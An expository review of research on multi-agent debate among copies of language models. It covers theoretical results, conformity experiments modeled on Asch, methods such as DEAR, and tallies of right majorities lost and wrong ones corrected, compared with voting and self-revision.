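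Whether a model's critique has any such advantage has to be tested. In Huang's experiments, models asked to find problems with their own answers made them worse more often than better, so their critique probably had a negative advantage. This also fits poorly with Choi's theorem, which covers a copy that reads only its own earlier answers and implies that its accuracy won't change. Liu and colleagues responded by training small Qwen models on pairs of their own conflicting solutions to the same problem, with a reward for reaching the right answer. They report that this improved both the models' debates and the answers each model gave on its own.

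Zhu's group uses confidence instead. Each copy states how sure it is from 0 to 10, and in their version of the model, confident answers carry more weight. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises each round. That condition is doubtful, because language models tend to be confident about their mistakes too. The group trained the copies to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. They also sampled ten initial answers and kept five that differed as much as possible, so that the right answer would more often be among them.

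With both changes, debate beat a vote over five answers from untrained copies by 0.2 to 6.2 points on all six main test sets with both models. The results don't include a vote over the trained copies' answers, so part of the gain may come from training that made the copies better at answering the questions, not only at discussing them. The panel also drew on ten initial answers, while the vote used five. Without the training, debates that started from varied answers beat the vote on most sets but scored about 2 points below it on the full MMLU with both models.

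Choi's group tried simpler ways of tilting the discussion. The most effective relied on knowing the right answer. Once a copy gave it, the program kept that answer for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, far above the initial vote. This shows how much a panel could gain if it never gave up a right answer, but, like the early self-correction experiments that Huang's group criticized, the method can't be used in practice. Choi and colleagues say that this version always beats voting by a large margin, but on arithmetic it reached only 94% after five rounds, against 99% for the initial vote. A panel that keeps its right answers should rarely lose a question it had already won, so something besides persuasion was probably hurting the arithmetic debates. One possible cause is the 512-token limit on replies, which could cut off a copy before it states its answer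 if it first discusses several peers' solutions.

Two other changes used the majority answer as a stand-in for the right one. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each copy adopted the majority answer with a 30% chance and otherwise answered afresh. These changes raised Qwen's average from 71–73% to 74–76%. This is an improvement to debate, as the group says, but all these scores are below the 76.9% that the same model got by voting before any discussion. The changes seem to work by reducing the influence of the discussion, because the result gets closer to a vote as the copies stick more closely to the majority.

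### Mixed panels and open-ended tasks

The martingale theorem requires that the copies an agent reads have, on average, the same belief as that agent. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. It can fail in the sparse design, a ring, though Choi and colleagues expect the deviation to be small over a few rounds. It also fails when the agents differ, so Choi and colleagues prove a version for mixed panels. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and another 30%, with equal total weights. After they read each other, the better one gets worse and the weaker one improves, but the expected value of their pooled belief stays at 0.6.

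This version requires every agent to have the same total weight, meaning they are all equally stubborn. If the agent that knows more is also harder to move, the panel's average belief rises. The result for a mixed panel therefore depends on whether the agents that know more are the stubborn ones, which is the same condition Zhu's group needs for confidence.

Other theorems favor debate because they start from different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi's result alongside one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can outperform a majority vote. Their conditions include an "initial correct seed", meaning that the panel has a right answer to begin with. The two results are compatible because Choi's copies can also start with a right answer among them, but have no way to recognize it.

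*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't apply to creative writing, where there is no fixed list of answers to count and quality is a matter of degree. Debate could therefore still improve such work, but this isn't evidence that it does. Choi's group had copies of Qwen summarize 30 news articles and found that the overlap with reference summaries barely changed over three rounds.

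### When copies share a misconception

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had already modeled debate in a way that suggests it does more harm than good. They assume that a language model first infers an underlying concept from the text it reads and then writes an answer that expresses the concept. Each peer answer it reads counts as further evidence for the concept that best explains that answer, and the effects of this evidence multiply.

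Suppose a question, read alone, favors the right concept over a wrong one by 10 to 1, and a certain wrong answer is twice as likely under the wrong concept. One peer with that answer reduces the odds to 10 to 2. Four such peers reduce them to 10 to 16, so the copy now favors the wrong concept, although each answer was weak evidence by itself. If all four peers got their answer from the same mistaken source, three of the answers added no new evidence, but the calculation still counts all four.

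Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, the concept they share increasingly determines the next answer, outweighing both the other answers and the question itself. When the models are identical, the chance that a round of debate changes the most likely concept falls toward zero as the panel grows. They define a misconception as a wrong concept that a model favors over the true one for more than half the questions that the true one generates. The panel's expected final accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. They argue that adding models is unlikely to help, because models trained on similar data tend to have the same misconceptions.

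In Choi's model a copy that sees a 3-to-2 split moves toward 3 to 2, whereas in this one a majority gains more than its share. A debate should therefore settle on the answer most copies started with. The theorems describe what happens as panels grow without limit, so they don't show how strong the effect is with three or five copies. Estornell and Liu therefore tested it by giving models 11 answers to a question and varying how many matched a randomly chosen target. Models were more likely to repeat the target when more of the 11 answers matched it, even though its popularity had no connection to whether it was right.

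They suggest three ways to change what the copies read: keeping only the most varied answers from each round, keeping only those most relevant to the question, and having a model list the errors in each answer and rewrite it before the other copies read it. With six copies of GPT-3.5 debating for ten rounds, combining all three raised accuracy over ordinary debate from 74% to 79% on high-school MMLU questions and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For several other models and test sets, the combination gained one point or nothing.

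The baselines don't include a majority vote, which is a serious omission because the theory is that debate converges on the majority. On arithmetic, ordinary debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53% for one copy to 88%. But a vote among six independent answers, each right half the time, would also score high if the wrong answers were scattered. So the experiment can't show whether the remedies make a discussion better than voting without one.

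Later theory has kept the focus on shared bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a 2026 conference paper, uses models of social dynamics from physics to predict a sudden shift, in which a panel settles on a common bias only once conformity passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their sampling. *TRACE* (2026) draws a practical rule from the correlation between copies, that an extra agent helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the agents already there. It acknowledges that it assumes, rather than proves, that the underlying theorem carries over to language models.

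## Five copies of GPT-4o: which answer changes come from peers

In Choi's model, a discussion can beat a vote only if right answers sway the copies more than wrong ones do. Testing this requires knowing which changes of answer the peers caused. Asch faced the same problem in his 1951 experiment, in which seven actors and one real participant took turns saying which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors all named the same wrong line before the participant spoke, and participants agreed with them about a third of the time. Asch could attribute this to the actors because he had also tested people alone, and they were wrong less than 1% of the time.

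People may follow a group because they think the others know something, which psychologists now call informational influence, or because they want the group's approval, which is called normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) that earlier experimenters had lumped different influences together. Asch's participants conformed less when they wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud, which suggests that approval mattered to some of them.

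A language model has no standing in the group to protect, although training on human ratings may have taught it to agree. Experimenters can still vary whether a copy sees its peers' reasoning or only their answers. A copy can check the reasoning, but if it sees only answers, it can just count how many peers gave each one. That count is still evidence, so a copy that follows it may be behaving sensibly.

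### Scripted peers

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 language models a version of Asch's test, using 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a set of hard reasoning tasks. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after six other agents had all given the same scripted answer. In some runs the model also saw five earlier discussions in which the six had always been right or always been wrong, to give it a reason to trust or doubt them. The table shows how often, in percent, the model's original answer changed for the better or worse.

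| Model | Peers right: wrong answers corrected | Peers wrong: right answers lost | Trusted peers now wrong: right answers lost | Doubted peers now right: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | n/a | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

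Qwen2-7B almost always adopted the group's answer, so it corrected nearly all its mistakes when the group was right and abandoned nearly all its right answers when the group was wrong. The larger models kept their own answers more often, but GPT-4o still gave up about a quarter of its right answers when six unfamiliar agents disagreed, and more than a third when the six agents had a good record.

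Weng and colleagues count all the losses in the last three columns as conformity, but the last column measures distrust, which is closer to the opposite. In that column, the model had found the right answer alone and the six peers also gave it, but the model then answered wrongly. Averaged over the largest model in each of five families, this rate was 47.2%, the highest of the three, so an average over all the columns would overstate how much the models followed their peers.

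The rate also counts every right answer that turned wrong, even if the new answer wasn't the one the peers gave or the model would have changed it anyway when asked a second time. Weng's group didn't measure how often that happens. The setup is very different from a cooperative debate, since a unanimous group of six speaks before the model has committed to an answer. In a debate, each copy has already answered, and the others often disagree among themselves.

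Asking the models to explain their answers didn't establish whether peers had influenced them. When the researchers asked about cases that met their definition of conformity, Llama 3 70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254 and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. The gap probably has more to do with how readily each model admits a fault than with how often peers influenced it.

### A control without peers

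*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a baseline for language models like the one Asch got by testing people alone. Five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro without seeing one another's work. The copies ran at temperature 0, but hosted models can vary slightly between calls even at that setting, and at least two copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these had no second-round records, which left 1,040 disputed questions and 5,200 answers.

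Each copy then answered the disputed questions again in three separate runs, always starting from its initial answer:

- In the self-revision run, it saw the question and its own earlier answer.
- In the answers-only run, it also saw the other four copies' answers.
- In the full-exchange run, it saw the four copies' answers and their reasoning.

The request to reconsider was the same each time, and no prompt mentioned a majority or asked for agreement. Suppose a copy first answers C, reads that three peers chose B, and switches to B. If it also switches to B in the self-revision run, the switch can't be attributed to the peers.

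The copies changed 37.0% of their answers in the self-revision run, where they saw nothing from peers. They changed 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Without the self-revision run as a control, the whole 46.9% would have looked like peer influence, but more than half of those changes came from copies that also changed their answer when revising alone.

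Hao and colleagues therefore set aside the 1,923 answers that had changed in the self-revision run. Of the remaining 3,277, the copies changed 960 (29.3%) to a peer's answer after seeing only their peers' answers. The group calls this strict conformity. In another 487 cases, a copy kept its answer in the first two runs and adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning.

The 37% covers only questions that had already split the panel, where GPT-4o's answers vary most, so it isn't a general rate for the model. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. On all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, copies changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

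The 29.3% also has a weakness, because it rests on a single self-revision call for each answer. A copy that kept its answer on that call might have changed it on a second one, and with only a few plausible options, the new answer would often have matched a peer's. So some of the 960 switches were probably not caused by the peers. The 1,923 answers that the group set aside must also include some that peers would have changed. A second run without peers would have shown how large the first of these errors is.

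### Do right answers pull harder?

Peers could be moving copies toward the truth or away from it. Here is how the changes divide:

| When the copy changed its answer | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In self-revision | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| On seeing peers' answers, after holding firm alone | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

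Under strict conformity, 31% of the switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 36% corrected a wrong answer and 33% replaced one wrong answer with another. Self-revision made 1.6 corrections for every right answer lost, but only because the copies had started with more wrong answers to these questions (3,282) than right ones (1,918). They corrected 22% of the wrong answers and lost 24% of the right ones.

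A fair comparison for peer influence has to take account of opportunity. Among the copies that were wrong and held firm alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, so nobody could correct them. Only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao's group therefore left out the wrong copies without a right peer, and sorted the rest by how many peers shared their initial answer. The table gives the percentage that switched, first on seeing answers alone and then with reasoning:

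| Peers sharing the copy's initial answer | Right copy adopts a wrong answer | Wrong copy adopts the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4 / 95.9 | 60.1 / 75.8 |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6 / 61.3 | 47.9 / 73.1 |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4 / 24.9 | 34.0 / 43.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 18.9 / 14.8 |

When copies saw only answers, wrong copies adopted the right answer 33.1% of the time and right copies adopted a wrong answer 24.4% of the time, with the two groups weighted to have the same mix of support. According to Choi's theory, discussion needs this kind of advantage to be useful. The 9-point gap is probably real, since its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 13 points.

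The advantage did not grow when the copies could read one another's reasoning, because they became more likely to switch both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, by about the same amount. With reasoning, wrong copies adopted the right answer 40.4% of the time and right copies adopted a wrong one 32.1% of the time, a gap of about 8 points.

The top row covers 98 cases in which a copy was right, kept its answer when alone, and had no peer that agreed with it. After reading the others' reasoning, the copy adopted a wrong answer in about 94 of them. This is the least favorable result for debate, because the main hope for discussion is that a lone copy with the right answer will persuade the others, or at least keep its answer.

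### How many peers have to be right

In ordinary debates, the number of right peers depends on how hard the question is, so Hao and colleagues also scripted the peers. They took 250 questions on which a copy had been wrong and had stayed wrong in self-revision, and showed it four invented peer answers, without reasoning. None of the four matched its own. This is how often the copy then answered correctly:

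| Right answers among the four peers | Copy answers correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

When one peer was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, a wrong copy corrected itself only about 8 percentage points more often than when no peer was right. The large jump in corrections came when the wrong answer lost its majority among the peers. But the copies did more than count answers, because when the peers split two against two, the copies were right 61% of the time, and picking one of the two popular answers at random would have been right at most about half the time. So GPT-4o could often recognize the right answer once it had seen it, but three matching wrong answers usually overrode that ability.

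Most questions don't put copies under this much pressure. In a separate test, Hao's group took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o had first answered correctly, including many questions on which all its copies agreed. When shown three peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer, GPT-4o gave up its right answer in only 5% of cases. On the disputed questions, copies that had the right answer and one supporter had switched to a wrong answer 42% of the time. Like the small models in Zhu's 2024 tests, GPT-4o conformed mainly when it was already unsure.

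### What a bad argument adds

A peer's reasoning might persuade a copy because it is sound or just because it looks like reasoning. To distinguish these possibilities, Hao's group showed a copy one peer's wrong answer in four forms: alone, with a claim that it was correct, with filler text, and with a plausible but mistaken argument about the question. The filler ran to a paragraph or two and included claims such as that the option fitted the overall context.

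GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of 500 trials when it saw only the answer, 64.8% with the claim, 78.2% with the filler and 87.0% with the mistaken argument. Under the same four conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it 20.0%, 23.8%, 11.8% and 37.2% of the time, and Qwen3-Plus 23.4%, 37.8%, 36.4% and 54.4%. A specific mistaken argument was the most persuasive for all three models. Compared with the answer alone, filler made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, but in another version of the experiment it hardly affected GPT-4o.

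The levels are much too high to describe an ordinary debate, because the researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. They also told the copy that its previous answer had been the right one, which was true in only 253 of the 500 trials. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally chosen the same wrong answer that the peer now proposed, so some of the apparent persuasion was the model returning to its own mistake. The differences between the four forms are more trustworthy, because every form used the same questions.

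### Better copies, same vote

After all these changes, the copies were more accurate on average. The panel was no more accurate for having talked:

| Stage | Copies' accuracy on disputed questions | Vote accuracy on all 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| After self-revision | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| After seeing peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
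| After seeing answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Of the 5,200 answers, about 190 more were right with full exchange than with self-revision. The vote was right on the same number of questions with both methods, because switching from self-revision to full exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others. Full exchange also used 57% more tokens.

For example, suppose three of five copies are right on each of two questions, so the majority vote is right on both. After a discussion, all five are right on the first question and only two on the second. The copies now have seven right answers instead of six, but the majority vote is right on only one question. A fourth or fifth right copy doesn't change a vote that three had already made right. Since copies tend to move toward the larger group, many of their gains will fall on panels whose vote was already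 right.

The five copies disagreed on only about a fifth of the questions, and Hao and colleagues ran the second round only on those. From the figures they give, all five copies must have given the same wrong answer to roughly 560 other questions, about half of the panel's initial errors. Neither a vote nor this kind of debate could have corrected those answers.

Self-revision did better here than in Huang's experiments, where it lowered accuracy. This is probably because the copies saw only their earlier option letter, without the reasoning behind it, and revised only where the panel was split. In effect, each copy got a fresh attempt at the uncertain questions. The study doesn't include a vote over ten independent answers, which would have been a useful comparison and used about as much compute as the full exchange.

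### Other models

Hao's group repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. DeepSeek's copies disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions and changed 12% of their answers in self-revision. Qwen3-Plus's copies changed 74% of their answers in self-revision but only 48% after seeing their peers' answers, so the peers made them less likely to change. Without the self-revision figure, the 48% would mislead a researcher about the peers' effect.

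Among answers that copies kept when revising alone, they then switched to a peer's answer about 22% of the time with DeepSeek and 39% with Qwen3-Plus. On MMLU-Pro, losses and corrections were nearly equal. DeepSeek lost 39 right answers and corrected 40 wrong ones, while Qwen3-Plus lost 37 and corrected 39. Corrections at least equaled losses in all eight combinations of model and test set, but only GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro had enough cases to distinguish the balance from an even split. Copies of Llama 3 8B agreed too often for peer influence to be studied.

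These results all come from a single round of exchange between copies of one model on multiple-choice questions. Longer debates might compound the errors or correct them.

### Making copies harder to sway

Telling a model to resist its peers might keep them from talking it out of right answers. Weng and colleagues replaced the usual instruction, that the model is a helpful assistant, with ones that encouraged independent thinking. They then measured the share of answers a model got right alone that stayed right both in the run with trusted peers and in the run with doubted peers. This share rose from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2-72B. Asking the models to double-check helped Llama more, raising its share to 68.5%, but made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow trusted peers into a mistake, with losses rising from 30.5% to 45.0%.

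Models do well on these tests mostly by sticking to their answers, because the peers are usually there to mislead them. Hao's group tried a similar instruction in a real panel, telling a copy to change its answer only if it could find a concrete flaw in it, not just because others had chosen differently. To decide which copies should get the instruction, they trained a simple statistical model to predict which ones would adopt a peer's answer, using only what is visible before the exchange, such as how many peers agree with the copy.

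Predicting which copies would switch worked fairly well, but the instruction meant as a remedy didn't. Among the 20% of copies predicted to be most likely to switch, it cut harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points, helpful ones by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the noise. The features that show a copy is under pressure from its peers don't show whether they are pushing it toward the right answer.

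When the researchers used the answer key to pick out copies that were right and at high risk of giving in, the same instruction raised those copies' accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. Like Choi's rule for locking in right answers, this selection requires knowing the answers in advance.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, control what each copy reads instead of telling it to be firm. After every round, their system, DEAR, measures how similar the copies' conclusions and reasoning are. One small network uses these similarities to choose which peers each copy reads next, and another uses them to set how randomly each copy samples. The researchers trained both networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that led to a correct final answer, and left the language models unchanged.

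In one example, three copies had to work out how many loops a physics diagram contained from a factor of 1/(4π)⁶ in a formula. The answer is three, because each loop contributes 1/(4π)². One copy said three and the other two said six, so a majority vote would have chosen six. DEAR let the two read the first copy's response but didn't show it theirs. One of the two recalculated and switched to three, and the other did so a round later.

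The group measured how often a copy in the minority switched to the majority answer in the next round, separating right copies that gave in from wrong ones that were corrected. With three copies of Qwen3-8B, the percentages were:

| Test set | Right copy gives in: Du's debate | Right copy gives in: DEAR | Wrong copy corrected: Du's debate | Wrong copy corrected: DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3 | 12.5 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
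| MATH-500 | 51.4 | 18.3 | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5 | 14.2 | 74.5 | 94.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7 | 18.3 | 79.3 | 86.7 |

So DEAR reduced the bad changes and increased the good ones, which Hao's instruction had failed to do. Over four sets of mathematics problems it averaged 72.3%, against 65.3% for Du's debate, 65.2% for a vote over the three initial answers and 66.6% for a vote over 16 samples. It also used less than half the tokens of the 16-sample vote. On 400 GSM-Hard problems, it beat the three-answer vote by 13 points, too large a gap to be luck.

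Wu and colleagues don't say how many cases the percentages in the table are based on, and on GSM8K, where the panel is nearly always right, a correct copy must rarely face a wrong majority. They tested a version in which the copies read no peers but report only its accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the changes in the table would have happened without peers. Their tests on stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compare DEAR only with other debate methods, not with voting.

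It also isn't clear how the system tells good influence from bad, since similarity between answers doesn't reveal which one is right. The networks may learn which copies are more reliable. Their input identifies each copy, and each copy has its own persona, such as a careful reader or a fact checker, so training on questions with known answers could teach them to favor some personas over others. The results Wu's group reports with GPT-4o-mini partly fit this explanation. On TruthfulQA, DEAR beat Du's debate by 11.5 points after training on question answering, but by only 4 points after training on school mathematics, where the personas were different. Wu's group attributes the drop to a shift in the similarity scores between the two kinds of task.

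## Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

When Hao's copies of GPT-4o exchanged their reasoning instead of revising alone, the panel's vote improved on as many questions as it got worse on. Two other studies counted such gains and losses with different models. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that copies did better revising alone than reading one another's work, but *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) found that debates turned more than three times as many majorities from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

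### Ten copies with and without peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran panels of ten copies of one small open model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral-3-8B). The copies answered separately and then revised twice. At each revision, a debating copy received its own previous answer and the other nine copies' answers, with their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of their reasoning. It was instructed to evaluate this reasoning carefully because the others might be wrong. The panel's answer was the most frequent one.

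There were two controls. In self-revision, a copy got the same prompt and its own previous answer, but nothing from peers. In the other, it got reasoning that copies had written about unrelated problems, which separates the effect of the peers' arguments from the effect of having more text in the prompt.

The questions came from GSM-Hard and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic, which the researchers call MMLU-Hard. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems. All the other scores come from 100 questions, and each experiment ran three times. The table gives the percentage right:

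| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-revision beat debate in all six rows, and unrelated reasoning beat it in five. Qwen did better on GSM-Hard after reading solutions to other problems than after reading nine solutions to the problem it was working on.

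On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 20.7% with debate, which was lower than with a single answer, and 48.3% with self-revision. That gap is far too large to be luck. The smaller gaps are less certain, since the margin of error on a 100-question score is at least 5 points. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature, Qwen's self-revision score on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, slightly below debate's 61.7%.

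Self-revision helped a lot here, although it lowered accuracy in Huang's experiments, probably because it worked as a fresh attempt with more room for reasoning. The prompt for the initial answers asked for at most four lines of working, while the revision prompt had no such limit. A revising copy also saw only its earlier answer, without the reasoning behind it. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's ten initial answers included the right one for only 39.7% of problems, so no vote over them could have scored higher than that. After two revisions, the panel scored about 60% with or without peers. Choi's theorem, in which a copy's expected accuracy stays constant, cannot account for this rise.

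### How the panels lost right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate lost right answers. Copies adopted the most common answer, copies that had been right gave up their answers after seeing peers' reasoning, and right answers that some copies still gave lost the vote.

Their measure of how often copies adopt the most common answer is hard to interpret because it seems to include copies that had held that answer all along. After the debate, 85.5% of Qwen's answers on MMLU-Hard matched the most common peer answer from the previous round, which the researchers call sycophancy. But about 87% of Qwen's copies already gave their panel's most common answer before any exchange. In the control with unrelated reasoning, the rate was about 25%, which is what chance would produce with four options.

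Agreement within panels is better evidence of conformity. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of Qwen's copies gave the panel's most common answer after debating, compared with 73.0% after self-revision. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Debate made the copies agree more without making the panels more accurate. In a smaller test with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, agreement reached 96.5%, and no panel changed its answer in the second exchange. Debate scored 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for self-revision.

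Ministral's copies had a different problem on GSM-Hard, where a copy with the right answer gave it up 70.0% of the time in the last exchange, while a wrong copy found the right answer 10.7% of the time. Agreement was lower after debate (42.3%) than after self-revision (55.2%), so the copies weren't converging on a shared mistake. The initial vote was right in about 83 of the 300 runs, and in at least 56 runs the debate ended with a wrong answer although most copies had started with the right one.

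The limit on reply length may explain part of this failure. On MMLU-Hard, the researchers first limited replies to 350 tokens, and 82.2% of Ministral's replies in the last round of debate were cut off before stating an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit against self-revision from 26.3 points to 3.3, but the researchers kept the 350-token limit on GSM-Hard. If the published token counts cover only the last round, as they appear to, Ministral's replies in that round averaged about 338 tokens, so many must have hit the limit. The researchers report that their program found an answer in more than 99% of replies, but a number in an unfinished solution may not be the answer. The limit may not explain everything, since a single Ministral copy with ten times the token limit scored only 18.7%. Still, the 28-point gap is weaker evidence of harmful persuasion than it first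 appears.

On GSM-Hard, peers led the other two models to abandon few right answers. Qwen's copies lost 6.9% of their right answers in debate and 6.2% when revising alone, so nearly all of that loss would have happened without peers.

The last kind of loss occurs in the vote. After Ministral's GSM-Hard debates, at least one copy had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but it won the vote only 20.7% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the figures for Llama were 69.3% and 45.0%. Such gaps appear whenever copies disagree, and even ten random guesses at a four-option question would include the right option 94% of the time. Self-revision left a larger gap than debate on MMLU-Hard with all three models (41.7 points for Llama), so the gap doesn't show that debate did harm.

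Fewer panels contained a right answer after debate than after self-revision. On MMLU-Hard, 74.3% of Qwen's panels had at least one right copy after debate, compared with 87.7% after self-revision. This loss matters because voting cannot recover an answer that no copy still gives.

### What the exchange costs in tokens

According to Bertalanič and Fortuna, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision. Nearly all the extra tokens were text that the copies read. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies wrote about as much per problem in debate (2,428 tokens) as in self-revision (2,336), but they read 15,812 tokens in debate, compared with 3,060 in self-revision.

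If each of N copies reads K peers, the panel reads N × K solutions in every round. When every copy reads all the others, this is N × (N − 1), so three copies read 6 solutions per round and ten copies read 90. The number of copies has roughly tripled, but the reading has grown fifteenfold. Qwen's results on GSM-Hard show the effect of adding peers to a panel of ten:

| Peers each copy reads | Tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) |
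|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-revision) | 5,396 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 8,251 | 59.7 |
| 4 | 11,134 | 56.7 |
| 9 | 18,240 | 58.8 |

Copies that read two peers' solutions did as well as copies that read nine, and used less than half the tokens. Each peer beyond the second adds about 140 tokens per copy, the length to which the researchers cut each solution. Passing on full solutions would use more.

These counts seem to cover only the last round. A single Qwen answer took 207 tokens, so thirty would take 6,210, more than the 5,396 listed for ten copies answering three times. Adding the other rounds lowers Qwen's ratio from 3.4 to about 3.0. The bill may rise less than that, because many providers charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes.

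A single copy with a higher token limit and a prompt to check its work sometimes gave the best accuracy for the tokens used. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7% this way with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. Ministral scored 70.0% this way, higher than any of its panels. On GSM-Hard, however, Qwen's single longer answer scored only 43.5%, well below the panels.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, using 100 questions from each test. Its copies changed only 2% to 6% of their answers per round, compared with 20% to 70% in the main experiments, so debate had less room to help or harm. On GSM-Hard, the vote over ten initial answers scored 73%, debate 72% and self-revision about 74%. On MMLU-Hard, the vote scored 86%, debate 90% and self-revision 87%. In the first exchange on MMLU-Hard, 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right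 and 0.6% from right to wrong.

That is debate's largest lead over self-revision among the paper's panels of copies of a single model, but 3 points is three questions. Debate also used nearly 15 times as many tokens as a single answer, which scored 85%. It used 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens as self-revision, a smaller increase than for the other models, because long reasoning makes up more of the total.

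### A table of collapses and corrections

Li and colleagues recorded whether a panel's majority was right before and after each debate. Three copies of one model answered a multiple-choice question, then read one another's responses and revised for three rounds. This is the result for GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 200 MMLU-Pro questions with its reasoning mode off:

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
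|---|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the debates had done almost nothing, but they changed the outcome of 11 questions. The change in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of collapses, divided by the number of questions:

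(5 − 6) / 200 = −0.5 points

The table also helps explain why debate is harder to profit from when a model is already good. GLM-4.6 lost 3.9% of its right majorities and repaired 10.4% of its wrong ones, yet its score fell, because it had three times as many right majorities to lose. If a is the accuracy of the initial vote, debate raises the score only when

(share of wrong majorities repaired) / (share of right majorities lost) > a / (1 − a)

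At a starting accuracy of 76%, the ratio on the left has to exceed 3.2, but GLM-4.6's ratio was 2.6. The threshold is 1 for a panel that starts at 50% and 9 for one that starts at 90%.

The main results cover 6,925 MMLU-Pro debates with six models, in which 253 right majorities collapsed. In 149 of these, the majority went wrong in the first round. Three small open models account for 248 of the collapses. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had one each in 200 debates. GPT-5.4-mini also made ten corrections, and its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.0%.

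A wider comparison covers 14 models from seven families. The table gives the average share of right majorities that each family lost:

| Family | Models | Right majorities lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.0 |
| Google | 2 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 1 | 8.5 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen | 6 | 25.1 |

The Qwen figure is largely an artifact. Four of the six Qwen models ran with reasoning on and a limit of about 1,024 tokens per reply. Most of their replies stopped before giving a final answer, so the program guessed the answer from the text, for example by taking the last option letter. When Li and colleagues reran the four models with reasoning off, their losses fell from 22–48% to 2–7%. With those reruns, the Qwen average is about 4%, and the differences between model families are much smaller.

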